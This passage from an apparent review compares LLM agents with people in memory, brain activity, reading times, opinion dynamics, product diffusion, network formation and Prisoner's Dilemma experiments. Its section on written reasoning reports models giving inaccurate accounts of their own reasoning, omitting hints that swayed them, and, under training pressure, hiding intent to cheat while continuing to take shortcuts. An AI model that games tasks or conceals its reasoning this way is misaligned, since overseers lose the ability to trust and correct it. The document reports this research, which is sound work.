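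Training can also make a model's memory less like ours. In some tasks, people remember concrete nouns like "hammer" better than abstract ones like "justice". Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024), in *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, found the same advantage early in the training of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The advantage had faded by the end of training in all but the two smallest models.

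Models differ most from people in how much they remember. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People could repeat about seven digits on average, while every model could repeat 20. Telling the models to imitate someone with a limited memory made little difference on most tasks. A program helped more by making the model summarise what it read in at most four notes and then answer from the notes alone.

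The program made the models' scores more like people's, but not their mistakes. When people got one digit wrong, they got the next one wrong 71% of the time. Models with the four notes did so 94% of the time, because they often left off the end of the list. The figure was 56% for models told to imitate a limited memory, which tended to change a digit or two in the middle. So the program produced something closer to an average match than a process match.

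The work on circuits supports a narrow similarity in procedure, in that both people and models can use a cue to recover where something occurred and what came near it. In an agent, this procedure works only on text already in the prompt. Ines's induction heads can't recover the story about the school closing if her program did not retrieve it. Whether she forgets as people do therefore depends at least as much on the program's scoring formula as on the model.

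### Predicting brain activity

To compare a model with the brain, researchers record people's brain activity while they read or listen to a text, and run the same text through the model. They then fit a regression that predicts the activity at each place in the brain from the numbers in one of the model's layers, and test it on text they kept aside. One way to score the predictions is:

brain score = 1 − (squared error of the prediction / squared error of always guessing the average)

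A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect.

An influential study found that the activity of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, could account for all the predictable variation in one set of brain recordings. Some people took this as evidence that the brain, like GPT-2, is optimised to predict the next word. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed that study's three datasets in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), concentrating on one in which people read short passages.

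The original study split the sentences at random, so the training and test data could contain sentences from the same passage. Because brain activity changes slowly, a regression can do well just by using the scans from neighbouring sentences. To show this, Feghhi and colleagues built features with no information about language, only about which scans came from the same passage and how close together they were. These features predicted brain activity better than GPT-2 XL did, and accounted for 82% and 63% of what GPT-2 XL had explained in the dataset's two experiments.

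When Feghhi and colleagues kept whole passages apart, they could explain most of GPT-2 XL's remaining score with sentence length, position in the passage, and a fixed vector for each word. That vector is the same for "bank" whether the sentence is about money or a river. Word senses and sentence structure, which are closer to what we would call understanding, added only a little.

More recent results are mixed. Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, compared eight small models (up to 1.7 billion parameters) with controls such as shuffled words and random features that change over time at a similar rate. In two datasets recorded with electrodes inside the skull, the models predicted brain activity better than the controls in only 67 of 432 comparisons. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges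 hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that models could predict brain activity in several languages. But how unlikely the model rated each word did not explain why some layers predicted brain activity better than others, although one would expect it to if next-word prediction were the link.

*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) has perhaps the best evidence that language models and brains follow a similar procedure. The models' early layers matched the brain's early responses to a word, and later layers matched its later responses. This ordering appeared as models got larger and had more context, and word predictability alone could not explain it. This result suggests that brains and models build some of the same information in a similar order, though they could still compute it differently.

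Most brain scores support a weaker claim, that a model's activity and a person's brain activity contain some of the same information about a text, as expected when both respond to the same text. Centaur's brain-imaging result had a similar problem, because its better match with the brain may only have reflected its better predictions of choices. The people in the language studies were only reading or listening. They did not have to decide whether to believe a neighbour or pass on what they heard, so we can learn very little from these studies about how a simulated resident would treat a rumour.

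### Reading times and surprise

People read unexpected words more slowly. To measure how unexpected a word is, researchers use its surprisal, which they can calculate from a language model's probabilities:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

After "The baker put the loaf in the", a model might give "oven" a probability of 1/2 and "piano" a probability of 1/1,024. The surprisal is then 1 bit for "oven" and 10 bits for "piano". Researchers test whether surprisal helps predict how long people spend on each word, after allowing for factors such as the word's length and frequency.

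Tests on GPT-2 in 2022 found that models better at predicting text were worse at predicting reading times. Later tests on more models had the same result, as *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) recounts. The main reason seems to be that larger models are too good at predicting rare words. After reading half a recipe, a small model might give "asafoetida" a probability of 1/1,024 (10 bits of surprisal) and a large one 1/16 (4 bits). Most people would still slow down at the word, so the small model's surprisal predicts their reading time better.

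This finding still holds in 2026, at least for the open models that researchers have tested. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) found that reading times were best predicted by models that behave much like simple counts of short word sequences. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rules out the explanation that larger models had already seen the test passages in training. Most of the evidence comes from English, though, and *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of Chinese, raises the possibility that the pattern varies by genre.

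*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) adds the most important qualification. Earlier work took probabilities from a model's last layer. This paper took them from the middle layers and found that larger models fitted human data at least as well as smaller ones. So a large model may form a more human-like prediction before its final one. Agents don't benefit from this, because their programs draw words from the final prediction.

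Language models' surprisal also underpredicts how much some sentences slow readers down. In "While the baker kneaded the dough rose", most readers first take the dough to be what the baker kneaded, and have to reinterpret the sentence at "rose". To test whether surprisal explains the delay, researchers use ordinary sentences to estimate how much reading time each extra bit of surprisal adds, then apply that rate to the difficult sentence. If each bit adds 4 milliseconds and the missing comma adds 5 bits at "rose", the predicted delay is 20 milliseconds. In experiments, people slow down much more than the models' surprisal predicts. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) tests one possible reason, that models keep more readings of a sentence open at once than people do.

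Reading times therefore suggest that people and models compute something similar, since both are sensitive to how predictable a word is, but that they do it in different ways. In a simulation, even a perfect match in surprisal would have little effect unless the agent's program used surprisal. A person who stumbles over an odd claim may reread it or start to doubt it. An agent like Ines uses about the same amount of computation on every word, and nothing in her program makes her reread.

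### The reasons agents write down

Many agents write some reasoning before they act. Ines might write, "Eva has just taken out a mortgage, so I should warn her," and then go to see Eva. The mortgage may be the reason Ines went, because what a model writes affects what it writes next. But written reasoning can also leave out or misdescribe what produced a choice, so a researcher can't conclude from it alone that the mortgage was the reason.

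In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school (add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and add the tens) rather than the one they had traced.

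Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested something closer to a social situation. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer, and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Similarly, if Ines believes a rumour because an important person repeated it, her written reasoning may leave that person out and mention only Eva's mortgage.

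Training can make this worse. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed that it meant to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to hide its intent and often went on cheating. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run that accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. A researcher who adjusts agents until their reasoning sounds human may also be making that reasoning less informative.

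People are often wrong about their own reasons too. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. So an agent that gives a false reason may still be like a person, but a human-sounding reason isn't enough to show that it processes information as people do.

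Written reasoning is more useful as a source of hypotheses. If Ines writes that she warned Eva because of the mortgage, a researcher can remove the mortgage from the prompt and see whether she still warns her. Gao and colleagues did something similar with GPT-4 in the 11–20 game. Its written explanation for choosing 19 was loss aversion, but it did not choose a lower number when the loss was fixed.

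In a group, an agent's stated reason can influence other agents even when it isn't the real one. If Ines tells Eva that Tom is usually right about these things, Eva's program will store that sentence and may retrieve it the next time Tom has news. Eva may then believe Tom for a reason that had nothing to do with why Ines passed on the rumour.

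## Simulated societies compared with theories of opinion, diffusion and networks

Once Ines has told Eva about the mill, Eva has to combine her own view with Ines's and perhaps with those of other neighbours. Social scientists have theories of how people do this, many of which can be written as one equation. A researcher can test LLM agents against such a theory by working out what it predicts, running the agents, finding the parameter values at which the equation fits them best, and comparing these with the values that fit people. If people gave their neighbours' opinions a weight of 0.4 and agents gave them 0.05, the two groups would be following different rules, even if the members of each group ended up agreeing.

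Few studies reach the last step. Most compare agents only with the theory, so their conclusions about people are no more reliable than the theory.

### Three rules for changing an opinion

Let an opinion be a number from 0 (the mill will certainly stay open) to 1 (it will certainly close). In Morris DeGroot's rule, from 1974, people simply average:

new opinion = weighted average of current opinions, including one's own

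Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added a pull towards the opinion a person started with:

new opinion = s × (weighted average of current opinions) + (1 − s) × first opinion

Here s is the person's susceptibility to influence. If s is 1, this is DeGroot's rule, and if s is 0, nobody changes their mind. Under the third rule, bounded confidence, people average only the opinions within some threshold of their own.

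Suppose Ines starts at 0.1, Eva at 0.3 and Tom at 0.9, and everyone hears everyone with equal weights. After one round, their opinions are:

| Rule | Ines | Eva | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeGroot | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen, susceptibility 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Bounded confidence, threshold 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The average of the three opinions is 0.43. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, Ines moves halfway from her first opinion to that average, which gives 0.5 × 0.43 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.27. In the bounded-confidence model, she ignores Tom, whose opinion is 0.8 away from hers, and averages her own opinion with Eva's.

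With a wider threshold of 0.7, bounded confidence gives 0.20, 0.43 and 0.60 after one round, and 0.41 for everyone after two. A researcher who saw only the final consensus could hardly distinguish this from DeGroot's 0.43. But the two rules' predictions for Ines differ by 0.23 after the first round, so individual updates distinguish the theories much better.

Even one round of updates can mislead, though. If the three ignored each other and each moved halfway towards a fixed opinion of 0.43, they would land on 0.27, 0.37 and 0.67, just as they do under Friedkin–Johnsen. The results differ only from the second round, when Friedkin–Johnsen opinions stay where they are and the drifting ones move on to 0.35, 0.40 and 0.55. Some language models drift in much the same way.

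### Drifting towards the truth

*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used ten GPT-3.5 agents whose personas included a starting belief. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet and another reacted to it, and a second language model scored the reaction from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The 15 topics all had a known answer. In some runs the claim was true (global warming is real) and in others it was false (global warming is a conspiracy). Opinions started evenly spread, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49.

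| Claim | Instruction to the agents | Final mean | Final standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | None | −1.33 | 0.60 |
| False | Strong confirmation bias | −0.90 | 1.24 |
| True | None | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| True | Strong confirmation bias | −0.10 | 1.52 |

Without special instructions, the agents moved towards agreement, as DeGroot's rule predicts, but they agreed on the truth instead of the average. In one run, all ten agents began by strongly believing that global warming was a hoax, and the group ended at −1.3. This cannot happen under any of the three rules, because when everyone holds the same opinion, nothing pulls them away from it. Agents that never met and gave their opinion ten times also tended to move towards the truth, so at least part of what looked like social influence was the model returning to its default answer. The drift was weaker when ten agents all began by denying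 that global warming was real, as they moved only from −2 to −1.2. GPT-4 and Vicuna-33B showed similar trends.

The instruction for strong confirmation bias told agents to believe only what supported their beliefs and to dismiss everything else. Opinions then stayed spread out, which Chuang and colleagues count as replicating the results of hand-written models with confirmation bias. But this is weak evidence that the agents resemble people, because they were told to dismiss contrary information and did so, and for true claims the final spread of 1.52 was about what they started with. People show confirmation bias without being told to, whereas agents without the instruction gave up their assigned beliefs rather easily.

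### Fitting the rules to agents

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, measured this drift by adding it to the equation:

new opinion = a × own current opinion + n × neighbours' average + f × first opinion + d × fixed opinion

The four weights add up to 1, and the fixed opinion is the same for every agent. The researchers ran networks of 30 agents on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The agents discussed climate change, vaccines and gun control, and the researchers fitted versions of the equation with and without each term. Including the fixed opinion cut the error in predicting the group's average by up to 88%. The weight on an agent's first opinion never exceeded 0.04, so the Friedkin–Johnsen model predicted hardly better than the DeGroot model. Giving more weight to like-minded neighbours, a smoother version of bounded confidence, also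 made almost no difference.

For Llama 3.1 on gun control, the fitted weights were 0.669 on the agent's current opinion, 0.004 on its neighbours, 0.038 on its first opinion and 0.289 on a fixed opinion of 0.85 (the scale runs from −1 to 1). Take an agent that started at −0.5, is still there, and has only neighbours who agree with it. Its next opinion is

0.711 × (−0.5) + 0.289 × 0.85 = −0.11

All three classical rules predict that it will stay at −0.5. But Llama 3.1 was the extreme case. On gun control, Gemma 3 gave its neighbours about as much weight as the fixed opinion (0.165 and 0.172), but on vaccines it gave them almost none. Probine and colleagues suggest that newer models may give more weight to the conversation, although three models are too few to tell.

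They also report that other researchers reached different conclusions. Some found that DeGroot or Friedkin–Johnsen fits small groups of agents, another that bounded confidence fits single steps, and another that agents don't reach the consensus DeGroot predicts. The models and set-ups differed, so all of these could be right. But the conclusion also depends on which theories are tested. A researcher who fitted only Friedkin–Johnsen to one round of the drifting Ines, Eva and Tom would get a perfect fit and conclude that they were stubborn people who listened to each other.

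Probine and colleagues point out that the fixed opinion could also reflect effects of the prompt or errors in turning posts into numbers, so it might not be the model's "belief". To apply theories of opinion, researchers must convert agents' sentences into numbers, and the conversion can go badly wrong. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) reports that, in early trials, a measure of similarity in meaning could not distinguish endorsing a claim from rebutting it. Two language models that judged the agents' stances agreed on only 44% of the labels.

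The main experiment used seven small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Agents that saw a feed of other agents' popular posts wrote final posts that were slightly more alike in wording than those of agents that saw only the topic. The effect on opinions was less clear. In the core group of four models, the feed made dissenting agents less likely to keep their side of the issue, but this effect was not reliable in the three larger variants. A researcher who measured only wording might have wrongly reported a consensus.

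Some simulations have the theory built into their code. *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (Reji, 2026) simulated 15 days of reactions to an anti-immigration march in Dublin. Mistral 7B wrote the posts of 100 agents, but a hand-written formula updated their attitudes, with settings for openness, conformity and trust in peers. If these agents come to resemble their neighbours, the resemblance is poor evidence about how a language model responds to neighbours, because the formula at least partly caused it.

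### From a slight to a reaction

Opinion rules reduce a message to one number. Social information processing theory, from psychology, describes more of the steps between an event and a reaction. A person notices cues, interprets them, settles on a goal, thinks of possible responses and evaluates them.

In *LLMs are Introvert*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 200 people and 200 LLM agents five stories, including one in which a close friend held a party and left them out. Both groups answered 13 questions covering the theory's stages, such as how angry they would feel, whether they would want revenge and whether they would forgive the friend after an apology. The agents' answers varied less than people's and were rarely extreme.

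The agents' answers were also more strongly correlated with one another than people's were. Most of the agents' correlations were above 0.6 in absolute value, and the one between threatening the other person and trying to hurt them reached 0.86. People's answers were correlated mainly where one would expect, as with anger and aggression. An agent that had taken offence tended to be hostile in all its answers, whereas a person can be furious and still forgive.

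This is a better test than comparing averages because it measures how one stage relates to the next. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agents process social situations too rigidly. That may be right, but people also answer questionnaires carelessly, and the resulting noise weakens the correlations. Asking the same people the questions twice, as Park, Zou and colleagues did in their interview study, would show how much of the difference is noise.

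Zhang and colleagues then had agents work through the theory's stages in writing before acting, and gave them a memory guided by emotion. In simulations of three Reddit discussions, the agents' match with real users' stances rose from 0.63 to 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. The error in the group's average attitude roughly halved, from 0.108 to 0.052, but the error in the diversity of attitudes hardly changed (0.087 to 0.082). These improvements don't show that the model now goes through the human stages, since what a model writes before acting can differ from what produces the action.

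### How a new product spreads

Frank Bass's model of 1969 describes how a product such as colour television spreads through a population:

share of people adopting this year = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

F is the share of people who already have the product, p is the influence of advertising and q is the influence of other people. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.15, adoption starts at 1% of people a year. Once half the population has the product, the rate is (0.01 + 0.075) × 0.5, or 4.25% a year. At 90% it falls to 1.45%, because few people are left to adopt. The total therefore follows an S-shaped curve. In the agent-based version, advertising leads an agent to adopt with probability p, and its neighbours lead it to adopt with probability q times the share of them who have adopted.

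*Too Human to Model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2025) describes a thought experiment in which language models replace this rule. Its 100 agents include Novy, who loves new technology, and Stony, who distrusts it. One step in the Bass model often represents a year, so one conversation between Novy and Stony has to represent a year of contact. If they talk freely, most of the text will be about the weather, so the modeller has to keep them talking about the product. Stony might also adopt the product because Novy reminds him of a demonstration he never saw.

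The most serious problem is how Stony should decide. If the modeller tells him to count the friends who have adopted and compare the price with a limit, the conversations are unnecessary, and the modeller has only translated the hand-written rule into English. Zeng and colleagues call agents like Stony "too human", meaning that they produce too much detail for a model that is meant to simplify, not that they decide as people do.

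This problem is smaller for a researcher who wants to test the agents rather than explain how products spread. The researcher can estimate p and q afterwards instead of putting them in the prompt. They could place many copies of Stony among neighbours of whom none, a quarter or half have adopted, and record how often he adopts. If the probability of adoption rises in proportion to the share of neighbours who have adopted, the slope gives q, which the researcher can compare with a value estimated from people.

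Matching the S-shaped curve alone would be much less informative. Zeng and colleagues base their personas on a typology that runs from innovators to laggards. Suppose there are 3 innovators, 13 early adopters, 34 agents in the early majority, 34 in the late majority and 16 laggards, and each group adopts a year after the one before. The cumulative totals are 3, 16, 50, 84 and 100, which form an S-shape even though the agents only acted according to their labels and did not influence one another.

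### Who connects with whom

Opinions and products spread through networks. Network researchers have found that people tend to link to those who already have many links (preferential attachment), to friends of their friends (triadic closure) and to people like themselves (homophily). In *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, Papachristou and Yuan (2024) found all three tendencies in GPT-3.5, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

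Some of Papachristou and Yuan's tests were easy to pass. In the test of triadic closure, the prompt gave each candidate's name and the friends they shared with the agent, so the agent had little else to base its choice on. In the test of homophily, a shared favourite colour mattered about as much as a shared hobby. They relate this to experiments in which people favour members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. The result could also mean that the models matched whatever traits the prompt listed, although a shared lucky number counted for less.

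They also tested for small worlds, which are networks with tight clusters but short paths between any two people. They started from a ring in which everyone was already linked to those nearby, and the model only chose where to move some of the links. Much of the clustering may therefore have come from the ring. But the resulting networks were more clustered than those of the standard theoretical model with the same amount of rewiring.

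A harder test used real networks, including Facebook friendships at American universities and calls within a company. Papachristou and Yuan deleted one of a person's real links and had an agent with that person's profile choose among the lost contact and several strangers. They then fitted this equation to the choices:

chance of choosing a candidate ∝ (number of links)ᵃ × (similarity)ʰ × (friends in common)ᶜ

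At Caltech, h was 0.65 for GPT-3.5 and 2.43 for Llama 3. Doubling a candidate's similarity score would multiply their odds of being chosen over an otherwise equal candidate by 1.6 with GPT-3.5 and by 5.4 with Llama 3. The models chose differently in the company, where h was negative for every model because agents playing employees preferred to connect with managers.

Some evidence suggests that models choose connections by the same rules as people. *Human nature also manifests in AI*, from the W. P. Carey School of Business, describes a survey in which people and models chose whom to connect with in the role of a student or an employee. Both tended to choose similar people when acting as students and higher-ranking people when acting as employees, and they ranked their reasons almost identically. However, the models' choices varied less than people's. Papachristou and Yuan also found that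 GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 exaggerated preferential attachment, linking to the best-connected agents and producing star-shaped networks. In the psychology experiments, too, models often reproduced the direction of an effect but exaggerated its size.

### When the prediction comes true for another reason

Zhao and colleagues stress that the rules that reproduce a pattern in a simulation may not be the ones that produce it in the real world. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same problem can arise within a simulation, where a rule may have the effect a theory predicts but not through the mechanism the theory describes.

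One study turned 23 social science hypotheses into single sentences, added each to the persona of every agent in one of four simulated worlds, and compared the result with a matched run without the sentence. Twelve of the sentences had a clear effect in the predicted direction.

One world was a block of 32 homes, inspired by Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Without any stated preference about neighbours in the personas, 5.8% of white households and 3.4% of Black households left in each half-year, a gap of 2.4 points. When every family was described as preferring not to live where most neighbours were not its own kind, the gap grew to 6.0 points, which supports the hypothesis within the simulation. But when households could choose as many actions as they liked, they mostly chatted and did chores, and decisions to move appeared in only one of six runs. Limiting them to one action per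 turn produced such decisions in all six.

In another world, 16 agents contributed credits to shared projects in groups that changed every round. The hypothesis was that generosity is contagious: people who see others give a lot will give more in their next group. Giving agents the sentence "You tend to do what the people around you were doing" raised average contributions from 5.9 to 7.7 credits. The sentence must have made them more generous in some way other than contagion, because they already gave 7.3 credits in the first round, compared with 5.7 without it, before anyone had seen what others gave. Contagion might still have played a part later, but finding out would require a run in which agents can't see each other's contributions.

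Other gaps appeared in the agents' action records. According to contact theory, getting to know people from other groups improves attitudes towards them. Households given a sentence to this effect directed 34% of their actions towards neighbours, compared with 43% for households without it, so they had less of the contact that was supposed to improve their attitudes.

The results also depended on wording, so a theory can appear to pass or fail because of how someone phrased it. Liu and colleagues wrote 26 versions of a sentence about disliking inequality, and half of them moved cooperation in the opposite direction from the prediction. A sentence about conditional cooperation (giving what you expect others to give) lost about two-thirds of its effect when moved from the end of the persona to near the start.

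### Yardsticks that may not fit people

Even a perfect fit to a theory is only indirect evidence about people. *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (Chuang and Rogers, 2023) distinguishes models deduced from principles, often psychological ones, from models derived from experiments on people. Researchers have rarely checked the first group's exact formulas against human data. The paper also splits every model into three parts: whom a person listens to, what others say, and how the listener's attitude changes. DeGroot's rule assumes that people say exactly what they think, so agents could depart from it because their messages don't match their opinions, even if they respond to messages as the rule predicts.

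The models' training data probably also includes descriptions of the theories. Homophily, Schelling's segregation model and the Bass curve are all in textbooks, so an agent could reproduce a textbook pattern from memory, and separate tests are needed to check for this. Memory can't explain everything, however, because confirmation bias is equally famous, yet the GPT-3.5 agents did not show it until they were prompted to.

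The agents in Liu and colleagues' discussion groups compromised much as DeGroot's averaging rule predicts, unlike the people in an earlier experiment. In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found that discussion pushed people's opinions further in the direction their group already favoured. Averaging can't produce this shift, because an average never lies outside the range of the opinions that go into it and, with equal weights, leaves the group's mean unchanged. Liu and colleagues had groups of four agents discuss a question, starting from opinions of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to 3. The mean moved only from 1.5 to about 1.4, and 69% of the final opinions lay between 1 and 2.

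## Simulated groups compared with human group experiments

Researchers can also compare agents with people directly, instead of through a theory such as DeGroot's or Bass's. They take an experiment that human groups have already done, put agents in the same positions under the same rules, and compare how the two groups behave. Unlike single questions, group experiments also test how agents respond to one another, because each player's choice changes the situation the others face in the next round.

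### A dilemma on a network

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Everyone earns more if all cooperate than if all defect, but a player never earns less by defecting. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, used a version in which players sit on a network and make one choice per round, which applies to all their neighbours. From each neighbour, a player earns:

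| Player's choice | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 7 | 0 |
| Defect | 10 | 0 |

A player with three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour earns 21 points by cooperating and 30 by defecting. But if everybody defects, everybody earns nothing. Game theorists call this a weak Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player earns nothing from a defector whether they cooperate or defect. *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation* explains that experimenters chose this version to encourage cooperation.

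The human baseline comes from *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a prisoner's dilemma* (2012), which shares two authors with the agent study. In the experiment, 625 people played on a square grid whose edges joined up, so that everyone had four neighbours. Another 604 played on an uneven network, where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Cooperation was about the same on both, although the shape of the network should have mattered if people copied whichever neighbour earned most. According to *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), cooperation fell from about 60% to a fairly steady 35%.

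Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues put an LLM agent in each position. In the prompt, they called the choices green and brown so that the model would be less likely to recognise the game. They also told the agent that its neighbours were human, which substantially affected its behaviour. After the first round, the prompt listed what the agent and its neighbours had chosen and earned in the previous round. In control runs, they rewired the network every round, giving each player new neighbours but the same number of them.

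Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues first tried nine open-weight models from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and SmolLM families on the lattice. Cooperation varied widely among the models. Llama 4 came closest to the human average, so they used it for the rest of the study. Cooperation among its agents also fell early and then levelled off, at similar levels on both networks.

The match on the lattice is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers chose the model, out of nine, for its fit. If nine unrelated models each had a one-in-five chance of matching this closely by luck, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%. The real chance is probably lower, since several of the nine were versions of Llama. The results on the uneven network are better evidence because the researchers did not use them to choose the model.

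### The same curve from more uniform players

Individual players differed widely in how often they cooperated, which the averages don't show. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues calculated the share of rounds in which each player cooperated. The table gives the mean of these shares, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 0.368 (0.170) | 0.291 (0.069) |
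| Uneven | 0.405 (0.158) | 0.314 (0.148) |
| Lattice, rewired every round | 0.292 (0.209) | 0.238 (0.047) |
| Uneven, rewired every round | 0.322 (0.209) | 0.361 (0.089) |

On the lattice, the agents' standard deviation was less than half the human one and close to what chance alone would produce. If every player cooperated at random 29% of the time for 50 rounds, the standard deviation would be √(0.29 × 0.71 / 50), or about 0.064. The agents varied nearly as much as people only on the fixed uneven network, perhaps because the agents' circumstances differed more there.

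The control runs provide a small test of whether agents and people follow the same rule. People cooperated about 8 percentage points less on the rewired networks than on the fixed ones. The agents cooperated 5 points less on the rewired lattice but 5 points more on the rewired uneven network. However, part of the human drop may be due to practice. In an earlier experiment of this kind, the same people played the rewired game after the fixed one.

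That earlier experiment also suggests why the agents were so uniform. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) had 169 students in Madrid play with the same payoffs on a lattice, each with eight neighbours. They then simulated a population in which everyone followed a simple rule based on the students' average behaviour. The simulation reproduced the level at which cooperation settled, but its players differed from one another less than the students did.

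In the first part of the experiment, 125 of the real students responded to their neighbours, 41 always or mostly defected, and three always or mostly cooperated. When Grujić and colleagues simulated this mixture, the spread was also about right. The Llama 4 agents resemble the simulation with a single rule, because one model with nearly the same prompt played every position. Adding a gender to the persona or varying the temperature at random did not make them varied enough. Agents running on Qwen3, the second-best model, were also too uniform.

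### What players do after cooperating

Conditional cooperation means cooperating more when others do. Grujić and colleagues found a version they call "moody" because it also depends on the player's own last move. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again when more of their neighbours had cooperated. Those who had just defected seldom cooperated next, and were if anything slightly less likely to do so when many neighbours had cooperated.

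We can estimate how moody the agents were from the figures that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues give for how often players repeated their last choice. On the lattice, people switched in 36% of rounds. A player who stops cooperating has to start again before stopping a second time, so about half of the switches, or 18% of rounds, were from cooperating to defecting. People cooperated in 36.8% of rounds, so they stopped after 18 / 36.8, or 49%, of them and continued after the other 51%. The same calculation gives the other figures in the last two rows:

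| On the lattice | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which they cooperated | 37% | 29% |
| Rounds in which they switched | 36% | 42% |
| Cooperated after cooperating | 51% | 28% |
| Cooperated after defecting | 28% | 30% |

A player's last move helps a lot in predicting the next one when the player is a person, but hardly at all when it is an agent. The link between people's moves arises partly because some people nearly always defect, but Grujić and colleagues found the moody pattern among the other players too.

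The gap is wider when players in similar neighbourhoods are compared. After agents cooperated, their probability of cooperating again differed from people's by 39 percentage points on average. After they defected, the difference was 22 points, and their probability of cooperating changed with their neighbours' behaviour in the opposite direction from people's. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues repeated the simulation 20 times and got consistent curves, so the result did not depend on a single run.

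Different rules can still lead to similar totals. If a player cooperates with probability c after cooperating and d after defecting, the long-run share of cooperation is

d / (1 − c + d)

With c = 0.6 and d = 0.2, the share is 0.2 / 0.6, or one third. With c = 0.2 and d = 0.4, it is 0.4 / 1.2, also one third. But if a campaign persuaded everyone to cooperate once, 60% of the first group would cooperate in the next round and only 20% of the second. A researcher who checked only the average before testing such a campaign on agents could badly misjudge its effect.

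The similar cooperation on both networks doesn't show which rule the agents follow either. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) found that a hand-written mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody players also cooperates equally on very different networks. The Llama 4 agents cooperated at similar levels on both networks without following the human rule.

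### Replacing agents with coin-flippers

The researchers who ran the human experiment suspected that some participants had played at random. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues therefore replaced 20% of the agents with players that cooperated half the time, whatever their neighbours did. On the lattice, this raised the correlation between the human and simulated round-to-round changes from 0.28 to 0.47. The spread between players and the response after cooperating also moved closer to the human results, but the response after defecting still sloped in the opposite direction from the human one. On the uneven network, the spread matched the human data slightly less well than before.

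They present 20% as an illustration and do not claim that it makes the agents humanlike. Their supplementary results for the lattice support this caution. The table gives average differences from the human data in percentage points. For the middle column, they ranked the people and the simulated players from least to most cooperative and compared those with the same rank.

| Share of random players | Group's cooperation in each round | Players of the same rank | Cooperation after cooperating |
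|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.3 | 10.1 | 38.8 |
| 20% | 9.3 | 8.1 | 24.6 |
| 60% | 3.7 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 11.9 | 2.7 |

By all three measures, a population with 60% coin-flippers was more like people than one made up entirely of LLM agents. The agents cooperated too little, so adding players who cooperate half the time moved the average towards the human one. People also happened to cooperate about half the time after cooperating, as coin-flippers do. But coin-flippers also cooperate half the time after defecting, and people did so only 28% of the time, so the closer match doesn't mean that most people flip coins.

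### Adding components until the agents match

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) started with a basic GPT-4o agent that summarised events, assessed the situation and made a decision. When it failed to reproduce a human result, they added a psychologically meaningful component, an extra question whose answer became part of the prompt. They counted an agent as validated if it showed a statistically significant effect in the same direction as in people.

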